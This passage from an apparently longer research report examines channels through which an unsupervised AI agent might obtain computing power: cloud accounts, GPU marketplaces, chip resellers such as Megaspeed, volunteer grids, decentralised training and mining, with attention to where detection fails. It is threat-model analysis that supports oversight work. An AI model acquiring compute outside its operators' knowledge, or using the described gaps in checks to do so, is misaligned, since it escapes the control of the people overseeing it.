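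Qu and colleagues also cite a developer whose agent wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. At that rate it would earn about $870 a month, slightly less than the $900 an agent would pay as one of seventy sharing the B300 server. MiniMax's M2.5 would be cheaper to run, at a quoted price of about a dollar an hour, or $168 for a week of continuous use. An agent with this income might therefore just cover its costs if it used a small model and the income lasted. One week's earnings, reported by the agent's developer, don't establish that it would.

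### How identity checks performed against Charles Parks

Dishonest customers have tested cloud providers' checks on new accounts for years, and one prosecution gives an unusually full account of how those checks worked. Between January and August 2021, Charles O. Parks III, of Omaha, Nebraska, defrauded two well-known providers of more than $3.5 million in computing services, according to *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York. He used the services to mine cryptocurrency worth nearly $1 million. They came to about $440,000 a month, enough to rent seven of the B300 servers at today's prices.

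This was fraud rather than a legitimate purchase, but Parks went through the same stages as an honest customer. He opened numerous accounts under various names, and the providers approved him for higher levels of service and let him defer payment, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York's *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024). He told one provider that the machines were for an online training company that did not exist, which shows that the stated purpose of an order is reliable only if the customer is honest.

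The providers noticed problems and asked Parks about questionable data usage and his growing unpaid balances. Reddick, drawing on the indictment in *Nebraska man allegedly defrauded cloud providers of millions via cryptojacking*, reports that Parks had five accounts at one company and that the grounds for suspension were "nonpayment and fraudulent activity". Twice he was using a new account within a day of losing the previous one. The provider identified bad accounts much faster than it recognised that the same man was behind them.

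The scheme lasted about eight months. In September 2022, after it had ended, Parks boasted on YouTube that a "crypto script" had spared him from working for the rest of the year. Police arrested him in April 2024, more than two and a half years after the scheme ended. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud that December, and in August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison and ordered him to forfeit $500,000 and a Mercedes-Benz. Prosecutors didn't explain in their announcements what first led investigators to him.

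The Parks case shows that the providers' checks were commercial ones, meant mainly to prevent losses and separate from any legal duty to identify customers. Parks's scheme depended on leaving bills unpaid, because he mined less than 30 cents' worth of cryptocurrency for every dollar of computing he used. An agent that earned enough to cover its computing bills and paid them on time would leave no such debt. However, a single case from 2021 can't establish how good the checks are now, and frauds that nobody discovers never reach court.

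## Rented GPU marketplaces and resellers

The providers that Parks defrauded owned the machines he used, so each had his account details, his bills and the hardware. Many other rentals go through GPU marketplaces or through resellers, which obtain hardware or computing time in bulk and rent it to their own customers. In both arrangements, different parties hold parts of the information that a single cloud provider would have.

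### How a marketplace rental works

To rent out a machine, its owner installs the marketplace's software on it. The software reports the GPU model, memory, storage and network speed, and runs test computations to check that the machine performs as it should. Some marketplaces keep testing and publish a reliability score based on how often the machine goes offline. Depending on the marketplace, the owner or the platform sets the price, or owners bid for each job.

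The renter picks a listing and supplies a container, which packages a program with the other software it needs. The container runs on the owner's machine, but the operating system keeps it apart from the owner's files and other renters' containers. This separation mainly protects the owner, because whoever administers a machine can usually read what a container stores on it or holds in memory, unless the hardware encrypts that data, which some newer Nvidia chips can do.

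Renters usually pay in advance. The marketplace holds the money, tracks how long the GPU runs, and pays the GPU's owner at intervals, minus a fee. On a token-based network, which pays owners in its own cryptocurrency, a program on the blockchain can do this instead. The renter locks up funds, the program releases them to the owner over time, and the rental ends when they run out.

| Form | Who knows the renter? | Who can see the machine? | Who can end the rental? |
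|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own cloud | The company | The company, within its own rules on access | The company |
| Brokered marketplace | The platform | The machine's owner | The platform or the owner |
| Token-based network with no central operator | The blockchain records a wallet address; a website that sells access may know more | The machine's owner | The owner, or the payment program when funds run out |

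On a marketplace, an owner who noticed something odd about a container normally wouldn't know the renter's name. The platform has the name but can't easily look inside the machine. To recognise an unsupervised agent, somebody would probably have to combine what the owner saw with the platform's customer records.

Token-based networks are often less decentralised than the last row implies. For example, io.net, which launched the Agent Compute service for agents, has its own token, but a company runs the website where customers rent computing power.

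### Advertised and working GPUs

An attack in 2024 showed how little io.net knew about its suppliers. The company was preparing to launch its token and rewarded people for connecting GPUs, even ones nobody rented, so people could profit by registering GPUs that didn't exist. To find the fakes, io.net introduced a "proof-of-work" test, a calculation that a machine with the advertised chip should be able to complete.

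On 25 April 2024, attackers broke into the io.net system that stored each machine's details and altered the descriptions. io.net said they reached only these records, not the GPUs. The company tightened its login procedure and had suppliers restart and update their software, and the number of active GPU connections fell from about 600,000 to about 10,000. Some of the missing machines were genuine but had not updated, so the drop doesn't measure the number of fakes. But when io.net launched Agent Compute nearly two years later, it advertised more than 10,000 GPUs, far closer to the lower figure.

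The attack is only indirect evidence about renters. Fake suppliers cost io.net money, so it had a strong reason to look for them and still struggled to identify them. It has much less reason to investigate a renter who pays on time.

Even an accurate count of connected GPUs overstates what a new customer could rent, because some machines are offline, already taken or too weak for a large model. Reliable figures for the share in use are scarce. Revenue is a better guide, since customers pay only for what they rent. Runpod, which rents out GPUs from partner data centres and independent owners, told TechCrunch in January 2026 that its annual sales rate had reached $120 million. That would rent about 5,000 H100s for a full year at the October price. AWS's sales in 2025 were about $129 billion, roughly a thousand times as much, though much of that came from services that don't use GPUs.

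The marketplaces have probably grown since those figures came out. They can certainly run many copies of an open-weight model, but far more hardware has gone through resellers.

### Resale and long leases

A reseller may own its servers, lease them or buy a block of another provider's capacity. Several companies can therefore stand between a chip's maker and its user. Nvidia sells most of its data-centre GPUs through distributors, server makers and cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*. Epoch AI also finds that a significant share passes through intermediaries. Each company has a contract with the next one in the chain but may know nothing about the companies further along.

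The data centre often belongs to yet another company, which supplies space, cooling and electricity to tenants that bring their own servers. These landlords measure what they sell in megawatts, so they know how much power a tenant draws but not necessarily who is using the tenant's machines over the internet.

These leases last for years, and the landlord's main worry is whether the tenant will pay. One seven-year contract from May 2025 covered 96 megawatts in Malaysia. It was worth $897 million, and the tenant had to provide a $300 million bank guarantee. Such a tenant gets far more financial scrutiny than someone opening a cloud account, but most of it comes before the machines start running. Afterwards the tenant can take on new customers or change the workload without placing another order.

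Sellers and governments may ask a buyer to state who will use the hardware, but the buyer can lie, as Parks did about the training company. In 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misrepresenting the end user of servers that may have contained Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025). In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of high-performance American AI chips, with at least 30 days' notice. Such permits record hardware leaving the country, but not the use of hardware in Malaysia by someone abroad.

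### How Chinese companies rented chips abroad

The United States restricts sales of Nvidia's most powerful chips to China. Until recently, though, a Chinese company could lawfully rent the same chips in another country, because the controls covered shipping the hardware but not using it remotely (Inquisitr, *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips*, 2026). A rule issued in November 2026 restricts such rentals.

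Many of the sellers were "neoclouds", newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. In a typical arrangement, a neocloud in Malaysia or a neighbouring country imported the servers, installed them in a leased data centre and gave a Chinese customer remote access. The customer could then train a model there and move the finished weights to China.

Getting the data to the servers could take some effort. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia, each with a suitcase of 15 hard drives. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there to train a model.

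Other rentals were much larger. Tencent, one of China's biggest technology companies, used thousands of Nvidia Blackwell chips in a data centre near Osaka, according to MEXC's *Tencent uses Datasection's Osaka and Sydney data centers* (2025). The site belonged to Datasection, a Japanese company that had previously sold marketing services. Tencent rented the chips through a third party, under contracts worth more than $1.2 billion for a large part of Datasection's first 15,000 Blackwell chips. In a smaller case, Chinese firms rented more than 2,300 Blackwell chips offshore, according to Introl's *Data Centers as Grid Stabilizers*.

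These rentals were enormous but drew little official action, mainly because they were legal. The landlord and the reseller had no general duty to turn away a Chinese customer. People in the industry knew about the rentals, and journalists wrote about them, well before the US government restricted them.

### What is known about Megaspeed

The best-documented reseller is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that Alice Huang founded in 2023 as a spin-off from a Chinese games business. Nvidia approved the company within four days of its creation, according to *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Free Malaysia Today. Megaspeed later became Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia.

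According to a Bloomberg investigation summarised by Thairath, Megaspeed imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, at a cost of $4.6 billion. Its imports were more than ten times the number of GPUs on io.net's network. The hardware was worth thousands of times Megaspeed's cash on hand, and the company didn't explain where the money came from.

Some of Megaspeed's money may have come from customers. *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes internal records, reviewed by Reuters, that list about $13.3 billion of contracts and other transactions in 2024 and 2025. The total overstates Megaspeed's business because it includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping deals. One frequent customer was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Two entries from March 2025 record refundable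 deposits from Apex of $2.12 billion and $1.52 billion, under an agreement running to March 2028.

The largest hardware orders in the records give an idea of the quantities:

| Order | Listed price | GPUs, if built in the usual way |
|---|---|---|
| 3,450 H100 servers, in two orders | $843 million | 27,600 |
| 3,066 H200 servers, in two orders | $746 million | 24,500 |
| 249 GB300 modules | $804 million | 17,900 |

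The last column is based on an assumed eight GPUs per server and 72 per GB300 module. Each module costs about $3.2 million, so it is probably a full rack. The orders total about 70,000 GPUs.

The GB300 order also seems to match a particular customer's contract. In a supplementary agreement worth $1.1 billion, Megaspeed was to provide Apex with another 44,820 petaflops of capacity by 28 February 2026. (A petaflop here is a thousand trillion operations per second.) A GB300 chip does about 2.5 petaflops on 16-bit numbers, so 249 racks give

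$$249 \times 72 \times 2.5 = 44{,}820$$

The exact match suggests that Megaspeed ordered the racks to supply Alibaba's subsidiary. It doesn't prove that they arrived or that Apex used them. Reuters could not establish which deals went through, who ultimately used all the equipment or whether Megaspeed had the necessary export licences.

Megaspeed placed that order in July 2025, a month after Nvidia stopped selling to it. The seller was Aivres Systems, a California company with ownership links to Inspur, a Chinese server maker on a US blacklist. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Malaysian trade records showing that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025. The chip count is within about 2% of the number ordered, so this may well be the same shipment.

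Nvidia has given different accounts of its dealings with Megaspeed. It now says that it banned all sales and shipments to the company in June 2025, and US officials confirm that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that month. In November 2025, however, Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and had heard that it did not. Nvidia also gave officials a count of the chips that Megaspeed had bought through its hardware partners, which Bloomberg found was 50,000 too low. At the very least, Nvidia did not reliably know where its chips had gone.

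#### How the company attracted attention

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. According to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), Commerce had identified suspicious activity while monitoring for diverted chips, though the statement doesn't describe it. Investigators requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025. In June they visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

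Bloomberg later used public records to compare the hardware Megaspeed had imported with the data-centre capacity it had declared, and found that the two didn't match. Such comparisons work because large computing installations need a lot of electricity. The 249 racks, for example, would draw roughly 35 megawatts.

Inspections gave mixed results. Megaspeed says visits by the Commerce Department, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia over six months found no evidence of illegal transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). In November 2025, Nvidia said its own checks had found everything in the right place. Nvidia told US officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Indonesian police raided the company's local unit in early 2026 and found unused racks but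 no Nvidia GPUs, according to a headline in *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026).

None of this establishes that Megaspeed smuggled chips into China. Free Malaysia Today reported that two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, but that link doesn't show that Megaspeed supplied the chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says that she left the company in August 2025. The US government cited a significant risk of diversion when it put Megaspeed and six other companies, including Apex, on its trade blacklist in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the order doesn't say a diversion took place, and found no criminal charges against Megaspeed in the documents and news coverage it reviewed. Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted restricted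 chips.

The blacklisting came about two years after the investigation began, and publicity seems to have hastened it. According to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), news that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with Alice Huang (no relation) had set off a political scandal, and members of Congress were pressing the Commerce Department to act.

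Bridge Data Centres ended Megaspeed's tenancy in Malaysia in February 2026, before the blacklisting, and gave its 68.4 megawatts to another customer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*. Another landlord, DayOne, was still renting 18 megawatts to Megaspeed's Malaysian unit when Megaspeed was blacklisted. DayOne told its lenders it would end the relationship within 90 days.

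### How an AI buyer would differ

Megaspeed knew who its customers were, because it signed contracts with them and took billions of dollars in deposits. The chip manufacturer, the government and the press had trouble working out who used the chips. An AI agent that rented from a reseller would be in a similar position to those customers. The reseller would have a customer on file, but the chip maker and the landlord would see only the reseller.

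The affair also shows that a buyer can legally make a very large purchase without having to explain what it is for. Officials and journalists asked whether chips had crossed a border and whether Chinese interests controlled the company. They had no reason to ask whether a human was directing the work, and they could not have found out from the shipping records, leases or accounts.

But Alibaba and Tencent could rent on this scale because they are well-known companies with lawyers, bankers, engineers and long credit histories, which an agent doesn't have. They could negotiate for months, pay deposits and send staff to a data centre. A model with no operator would need people to sign a seven-year lease or arrange a $300 million bank guarantee on its behalf, and those people would know that something unusual was going on, even if they misunderstood what.

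An agent working inside a large company is a more plausible buyer. If the company already leases thousands of GPUs, the agent doesn't need to pass any of these checks itself. The reseller and the landlord have already approved the company and would probably treat the agent's work as the company's own. Only the company would be well placed to notice the agent using the machines for something nobody had asked it to do.

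An agent that rented a single server would leave few of the traces that drew attention to Megaspeed. The server that can hold Kimi K3 draws perhaps 15 kilowatts, less than a thousandth of the capacity that DayOne rented out. It would already be installed in a data centre, so renting it would produce no customs record, new lease or noticeable change in the building's power demand.

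## Volunteer computing grids and training across scattered machines

Volunteer grids run mostly on home computers whose owners donate computing time, whereas marketplaces and resellers charge for hardware. The most widely used volunteer grid software is BOINC, the Berkeley Open Infrastructure for Network Computing, which David Anderson wrote at the University of California, Berkeley. It grew out of SETI@home, which began in 1999 and searched radio-telescope recordings for signals from extraterrestrial civilisations.

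### How BOINC shares out work

Each BOINC project runs its own server, and each volunteer installs a program called the client. Anderson (2019), in *BOINC*, describes how they work together:

1. The project cuts a large calculation into independent jobs, or work units, ideally of about an hour each.
2. The client contacts the server, describes the computer's hardware and requests work.
3. The client downloads the program and its input files. It normally runs the job at the lowest priority, so that the owner's own programs come first.
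4. The client uploads the result. If none arrives by the deadline, which may be several weeks away, the server sends the job to another computer.
5. To catch errors, the server gives the same job to two unrelated computers and compares their answers. If they disagree, it tries a third, and continues until enough answers match.
6. The volunteer receives credit, a score that measures the amount of computing done.

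Running every task twice would waste half the grid's capacity, so the server checks a computer less often once that computer has a record of correct answers.

These comparisons protect the project from faulty hardware and from volunteers who fake results to earn credit. To help protect volunteers, a project must sign its programs with a cryptographic key, preferably one stored on a computer that never goes online, so that someone who hacked the server couldn't use it to spread malware. Neither the comparisons nor the signing involves checking what the calculation is for.

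### Who may start a project

Anybody can start a volunteer computing project. BOINC's *Choosing and joining projects* states that BOINC and its host university have "no control over the creation" of projects and generally don't endorse them. BOINC does publish a list of "vetted" projects, for which its staff have communicated with the organisers and satisfied themselves that the computing matches the description on the project's website. Volunteers can also join an unlisted project by entering its web address. BOINC advises them to consider whether they trust the project, whether it explains its goals and who will own the results.

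A scientist who doesn't want to run a server can register with BOINC Central, a project at Berkeley. According to a guide from BOINC, users package their program in a container and submit jobs through a website.

Attracting volunteers is much harder than starting a project. Anderson estimated that a typical project costs about $100,000 a year, mostly for a few servers and a part-time administrator, and that money doesn't guarantee that anyone will join. People won't run software they haven't heard of, so, as Anderson (2022) writes in *A brief history of BOINC*, "Volunteer computing converts publicity to FLOPs." After an early burst of new projects, only about one a year appeared. BOINC Central introduced its container system in 2025, and by April 2026 two real research projects had used it. In such a small community, a stranger with an enormous job would probably attract attention even without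 a formal review.

### The size of the grids

SETI@home had wide press coverage in its first year and gained more than a million volunteers. *HEP@Home* (2004) puts its speed at 60 teraFLOPS (trillion operations per second), five times that of a large supercomputer at the time. The project moved to BOINC in 2005, which let its scientists update the analysis without making every volunteer install a new version, according to *SETI@home* (2025). Many volunteers disliked the change, and their total number fell from about 600,000 to 300,000. SETI@home stopped sending out work in March 2020.

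At the end of 2018, all the volunteer projects together had about 700,000 devices and averaged 93 petaFLOPS, or 93 thousand trillion operations per second. Anderson thought that hundreds of exaFLOPS, thousands of times as much, were within reach, since studies suggested that 5% to 10% of people who learned about volunteer computing would take part. But BOINC shrank instead, and in the latest update to his history, from April 2026, Anderson says it has 60,000 computers and the number is falling. He blames hot, noisy machines, higher electricity bills, worries about security and a lack of publicity.

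Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move, uses its own software and has lasted better. It passed one exaFLOPS (a billion billion operations per second) in spring 2020, when people joined to help with coronavirus research. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the project's peak at 2.43 exaFLOPS, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. Anderson describes the project as "holding steady" but gives no current figure.

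Folding@home's volunteer machines could not have trained a model as large as Mistral's Large 4, mostly for reasons other than their total speed. At its peak speed, the network could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly the amount used to train Large 4.

### Whether the owners know

In 2009, an Arizona school district discovered how much computing power it had been giving to SETI@home. *Space alien search costs Arizona school worker his job* (McGlothlen, 2009) says the district's IT director had installed the program on its computers in 2000. *SETI@home in spotlight after IT chief loses job* (2009) reports that it ran around the clock on more than 5,000 machines for nearly ten years. The district said the program had cost it over $1 million in electricity and other expenses and had interfered with classroom equipment. It expected to spend about a year and $1.2 million cleaning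 up, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *School IT director loses job over space alien hunt*.

SETI@home enthusiasts knew the IT director as "NEZ", one of the project's biggest contributors. Governing reports that he amassed 575 million hours of credit in nine years. That figure is probably a number of credits, because 5,000 computers running nonstop for nine years would total only about 394 million hours. SETI@home kept a good record of the work and credited it to his nickname, but the record did not name the school district that was paying for the electricity.

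He resigned in October 2009 after the district investigated suspicious activity. Gersema (2009), who obtained the district's records for the *Arizona Republic*, reports that officials also accused him of abusing his authority to buy and oversee equipment. Techdirt's *School Tech Guy Fired For Running SETI@Home?* adds that there was a criminal investigation and that the district alleged the theft of 18 computers. The district therefore seems to have discovered SETI@home during a wider inquiry into one employee. The extra cost had not alerted officials, since $1 million spread over 5,000 computers and ten years is only $20 per computer per year.

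The IT director was donating his employer's machines, so this was not a legitimate donation. The case is still useful because the person best placed to notice the program had installed it himself. An agent that manages an organisation's computers could be in the same position.

Charity Engine, by contrast, openly sells the computing time its volunteers donate. The company started in late 2011 and uses a version of BOINC. According to Channel Futures' *Charity Engine* (2012), it gives half the proceeds to charity. Volunteers get tickets for a prize draw instead of direct payments, which would come to only a dollar or two a month each. Anderson explains that big prizes motivate people more than the average amount they can expect to win. The company found some of its volunteers by bundling the software with computer games. Blumberg (2024), in slides for a BOINC workshop, says the company has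 also given more than a billion hours of computing to public-interest research.

A customer obtains credentials from the company and chooses from standard machine sizes, much as on a commercial cloud. According to Charity Engine's documentation, the customer can run containers or code in various programming languages. As on a GPU marketplace, the company has a record of the customer, but the computer's owner normally has no contact with them. A volunteer can see that the program is busy but cannot tell whether it is simulating a protein or doing a paying customer's work.

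Few others have copied the arrangement. Anderson says companies that tried to sell volunteers' computing capacity generally found that buyers didn't want their data on strangers' home computers.

### Why large language models fit badly

BOINC works well when a calculation splits into many pieces that don't depend on each other. One home computer can analyse a few minutes of radio signal while another analyses the next few, and it doesn't matter if one of them takes a week longer. BOINC's clients communicate only with the server, not with each other.

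A large language model can't easily be divided like this, first because it needs so much memory. Computers on volunteer grids averaged 11.4 GB of memory each in 2018, so Kimi K3's 1,561 GB download would fill the entire memory of 137 of them.

Network delay would then make the model very slow. A language model's layers have to run in order, so if each computer held a few of them, every token would have to pass through all 137 computers. If each hop across the internet took 30 milliseconds, one token would take about four seconds. Volunteers' desktop computers are also available only about 60% of the time. The chance that all 137 would be available at once is practically zero, so the grid would need several spare copies of every piece of the model.

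Petals, a volunteer network for running language models, reduces these problems by using GPUs, so each machine can hold and process more layers. Petals' *Run LLMs at home, BitTorrent-style* advertises up to six tokens a second for a 70-billion-parameter model. That is fast enough for a chatbot but slow for an agent, which may write thousands of tokens per task. By comparison, K3, a far larger model, can reach 223.7 tokens a second on eight GB300s.

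Training adds a bandwidth problem. Normally, each GPU in a run processes a different batch of data and computes a gradient, a list of small corrections, one for each of the model's parameters. The GPUs then average their gradients, update the model and start the next batch. They may do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*. Pluralis Research's *Decentralized Training Looms* puts the internet at roughly 100 to 1,000 times slower than the connections inside a data centre.

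Epoch AI calculated how long it would take to train DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, over home internet connections. At 60 megabits per second, a typical home upload speed, each exchange between machines would take about eight days. The training run needed about 235,000 exchanges, so it would have taken roughly 5,000 years.

### Training with fewer exchanges

In 2023, Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Instead of exchanging gradients at every step, each participant trains alone for a while and then shares only the overall change:

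1. All participants start from the same parameters, θ.
2. Each one, labelled *r*, trains its own copy for *H* steps on its own share of the data and ends with parameters θᵣ.
3. It calculates the change, Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ.
4. The participants exchange these changes, average them and all make the same update.

In its simplest form, with *R* participants, the update is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \Delta_r$$

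where α controls the size of the update. If α is 1, the new model is just the average of the participants' models. Everyone then starts again from θ_new.

The original experiments used up to 500 local steps with only a small loss of quality, according to Epoch AI. Later methods also compress the changes by sending only the largest ones and storing each with fewer bits. Each participant saves the parts left out and adds them to later exchanges.

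For a model with 10 billion parameters, a complete set of changes takes up 40 GB at 32 bits per parameter. The table shows how much one participant would have to upload over 500 training steps on a 60-megabit connection.

| Method | Exchanges | Data per exchange | Total upload | Upload time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange at every step | 500 | 40 GB | 20,000 GB | 31 days |
| DiLoCo with 500 local steps | 1 | 40 GB | 40 GB | 89 minutes |
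| 30 local steps, compressed 146 times | 17 | 0.27 GB | 4.7 GB | 10 minutes |

The last row uses the settings of Covenant-72B, a 2026 model. Each participant also has to download the others' changes, which takes more time.

DiLoCo becomes less efficient as more participants join, because their copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI reports that going from one participant to eight has about the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that trend continued, a run with 10,000 participants would need about six times as much compute as a data centre to get the same result.

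DiLoCo also doesn't reduce memory requirements, since every participant has to hold the whole model and the extra data that training requires. Pluralis Research, a company that develops training over the internet, instead splits the model so that each machine holds only some layers and passes its results to the next. This suits large models because doubling the width of the layers doubles the data that machines have to send but quadruples the arithmetic, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting.

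### The largest runs so far

Volunteers have trained small models over the internet for several years. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a 2021 community project that used consumer hardware to finish in 22 days a training run that would have taken over three months on a server with eight V100 GPUs. Runs have since become far larger. The compute figures below use the standard estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token of training data.

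| Model | Organiser | Parameters | Training FLOP | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 at once, by approval |
| Consilience (2025) | Nous Research | 40 billion | 3 × 10²³ | By approval |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Covenant AI, on its Templar network | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | At least 70 in total, open to anyone |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | Pluralis Research | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330, open to anyone |

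*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026) describes the largest of these. Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then took an average of 70 seconds to exchange their changes to the model, so their GPUs spent about 94% of the time computing. The figure for INTELLECT-1, which trained a much smaller model, was 82%.

Because anyone could join Covenant-72B, the organisers needed to catch participants who did no work or copied somebody else's. A program called a validator tested samples of the submitted changes to see whether they improved the model. It also compared the improvement on each participant's assigned data with the improvement on other data. An average of 24 participants submitted changes in each round, and the run used about 17 of the submissions. Participants earned rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain network. Like BOINC's duplicate jobs, these tests check whether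 participants did the work but don't identify them.

The finished model did about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B, from 2023. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for the Llama model, but scored slightly lower on some tests of common sense. Llama 2 70B used nearly twice as much compute, but the two models also learned from different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training over the internet. Both models are weak by the standards of late 2026.

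Each participant in Covenant-72B needed at least eight B200 GPUs, which ordinary home users don't have. The 17 participants whose work counted in a typical round had about 135 GPUs between them, a number that a single company could rent. Doing the same amount of computation on H100s would cost about $900,000, assuming 40% utilisation and the October price of $2.74 an hour.

Pluralis-8B is closer to the original idea of a volunteer grid. *Agora* (2026) reports that the 330 participating machines were mostly consumer GPUs on ordinary internet connections, and that machines joined and left throughout the 40-day run. For each unit of available computing power, they processed 63% as much text as H100s in a data centre.

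Reinforcement learning, another kind of training, divides more naturally into work units. A model attempts many problems, and its developers use the scores to improve it. Separate machines can generate the attempts without communicating with each other, even if their version of the model is a few updates old. According to Epoch AI, Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in this way in 2025 to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. The machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model. But Prime Intellect started from an existing open-weight model, and it returned to a central cluster to train the successor, INTELLECT-3.

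### How far this could grow

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest conventionally trained models. Compute for internet training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years.

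Epoch AI doubts that training over the internet will catch up this decade. It expects engineers to solve most of the bandwidth problem, but thinks organisers will struggle to gather enough machines. It judges how large a network could become by looking at Folding@home at its peak and the Bitcoin network, which has roughly $30 billion worth of equipment. These comparisons suggest that internet training networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. If training runs were also longer, the networks could train models on 50 to 5,000 times as much compute as before.

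The lower figure looks reasonable. Covenant-72B's published settings imply a speed of about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second, and Folding@home's peak was some 35 times as high. A run with 50 times Covenant-72B's compute would reach about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than the training compute of Mistral's Large 4. The upper figure is much more speculative because it depends on attracting as much money as Bitcoin has.

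The two runs from 2026 don't continue the 20-fold growth. Covenant-72B used about 1.6 times as much compute as Consilience, and Pluralis-8B used less than a tenth of that amount. Two runs are too few to show that growth has slowed, but they fit Epoch AI's view that machines will be harder to find than technical solutions.

### Could a run like this pass unnoticed?

The organisers of all these runs published what they were doing, and could hardly have recruited participants otherwise. Covenant-72B was especially visible because its participants had identifiers on a public blockchain and everyone on the network could see where their updates were stored. Each participant also had a full copy of the model and could test what it had learned. Participants are less likely to have this access when a model is split between machines, and *Unextractable Protocol Models* describes a design in which no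 participant obtains the complete weights.

People could watch such a run without knowing who was taking part. Lidin and colleagues could count only "at least" 70 participants, because they counted identifiers, which can change owners. An unsupervised agent with access to GPUs could have been one of them, but it would have been supplying computing power to somebody else's model in return for rewards, not acquiring any.

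To acquire compute this way, an agent would have to organise the run, publicise it, persuade owners of expensive GPUs to join and probably pay them. Many people would then know that somebody was training a model, how large it was and roughly how much compute it used. They might not know whether a person was in charge, because participants deal mainly with software, a website and a payment system. SETI@home's users admired NEZ for years without knowing who he was. But owners risking expensive hardware have good reason to question an unknown organiser, and so far the organisers of large runs have been companies with named staff.

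The bigger concern for governments is that training may no longer need a single conspicuous building. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that central clusters are attractive to regulators because they are easy to detect and few companies own them. It distinguishes community training over the internet from a large company training across several of its own data centres. The company's sites would still be easy to find. For example, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt run spread across about a dozen sites, which would average more than 800 megawatts each.

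A smaller private run could be less conspicuous than either, because an organisation that supplied all its own machines would need no recruits. The machines would still cost money, and any rented ones would appear in the sellers' accounts. Low-communication training reduces the need to put the hardware in one place, but it doesn't make the hardware cheaper. With $900,000, an agent could rent enough GPUs from one provider to match the computation used for Covenant-72B, without having to persuade 70 strangers to help.

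## Cryptocurrency mining networks

Cryptocurrency miners have assembled far more hardware than any volunteer grid, and no organiser had to recruit them. Mining shows how much hardware people can run without a government knowing where it is, and how the authorities eventually find some of it. However, an agent can't get computing power from a mining network, because miners exchange their computation for coins.

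### How proof of work pays strangers

A cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin records payments on a blockchain. Bitcoin miners compete to add each new block of transactions through a contest known as proof of work. A miner's machine combines the proposed block with an arbitrary number and runs the result through a hash function, a formula whose output looks random. If the output falls below a target, the miner may add the block. Otherwise, the machine changes the number and tries again.

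There is no known shortcut, so a miner's chance of winning depends on its hash rate, the number of guesses it makes per second:

$$\text{expected blocks per day} = 144 \times \frac{h}{H}$$

Here *h* is the miner's hash rate and *H* is the whole network's. Bitcoin regularly adjusts the target so that somebody finds a block about every ten minutes, or 144 times a day.

Finding a winning number takes a huge amount of guessing, but any computer on the Bitcoin network can check it almost instantly with a single calculation. BOINC, by contrast, has to run jobs twice to catch false results. The winning miner receives new coins and transaction fees at whatever address it wrote into the block. Miners therefore don't have to identify themselves to be paid, and the network has no central company that could ask who they are.

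A small miner working alone could wait a very long time for a reward. In late 2025 the Bitcoin network made about 1,030 exahashes (billion billion guesses) a second, so a modern machine making 200 trillion guesses a second would have found a block about once a century. Most miners therefore join a pool, which shares the rewards in proportion to the work each member proves. To measure that work, the pool sets each machine an easier version of the puzzle. Solving it proves that the machine is working, and very occasionally a solution also wins a block.

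A mining pool can see each member's hash rate, payment address and internet connection, and some pools also verify their members' identities. Pools' records are one of the main sources of evidence on where mining takes place.

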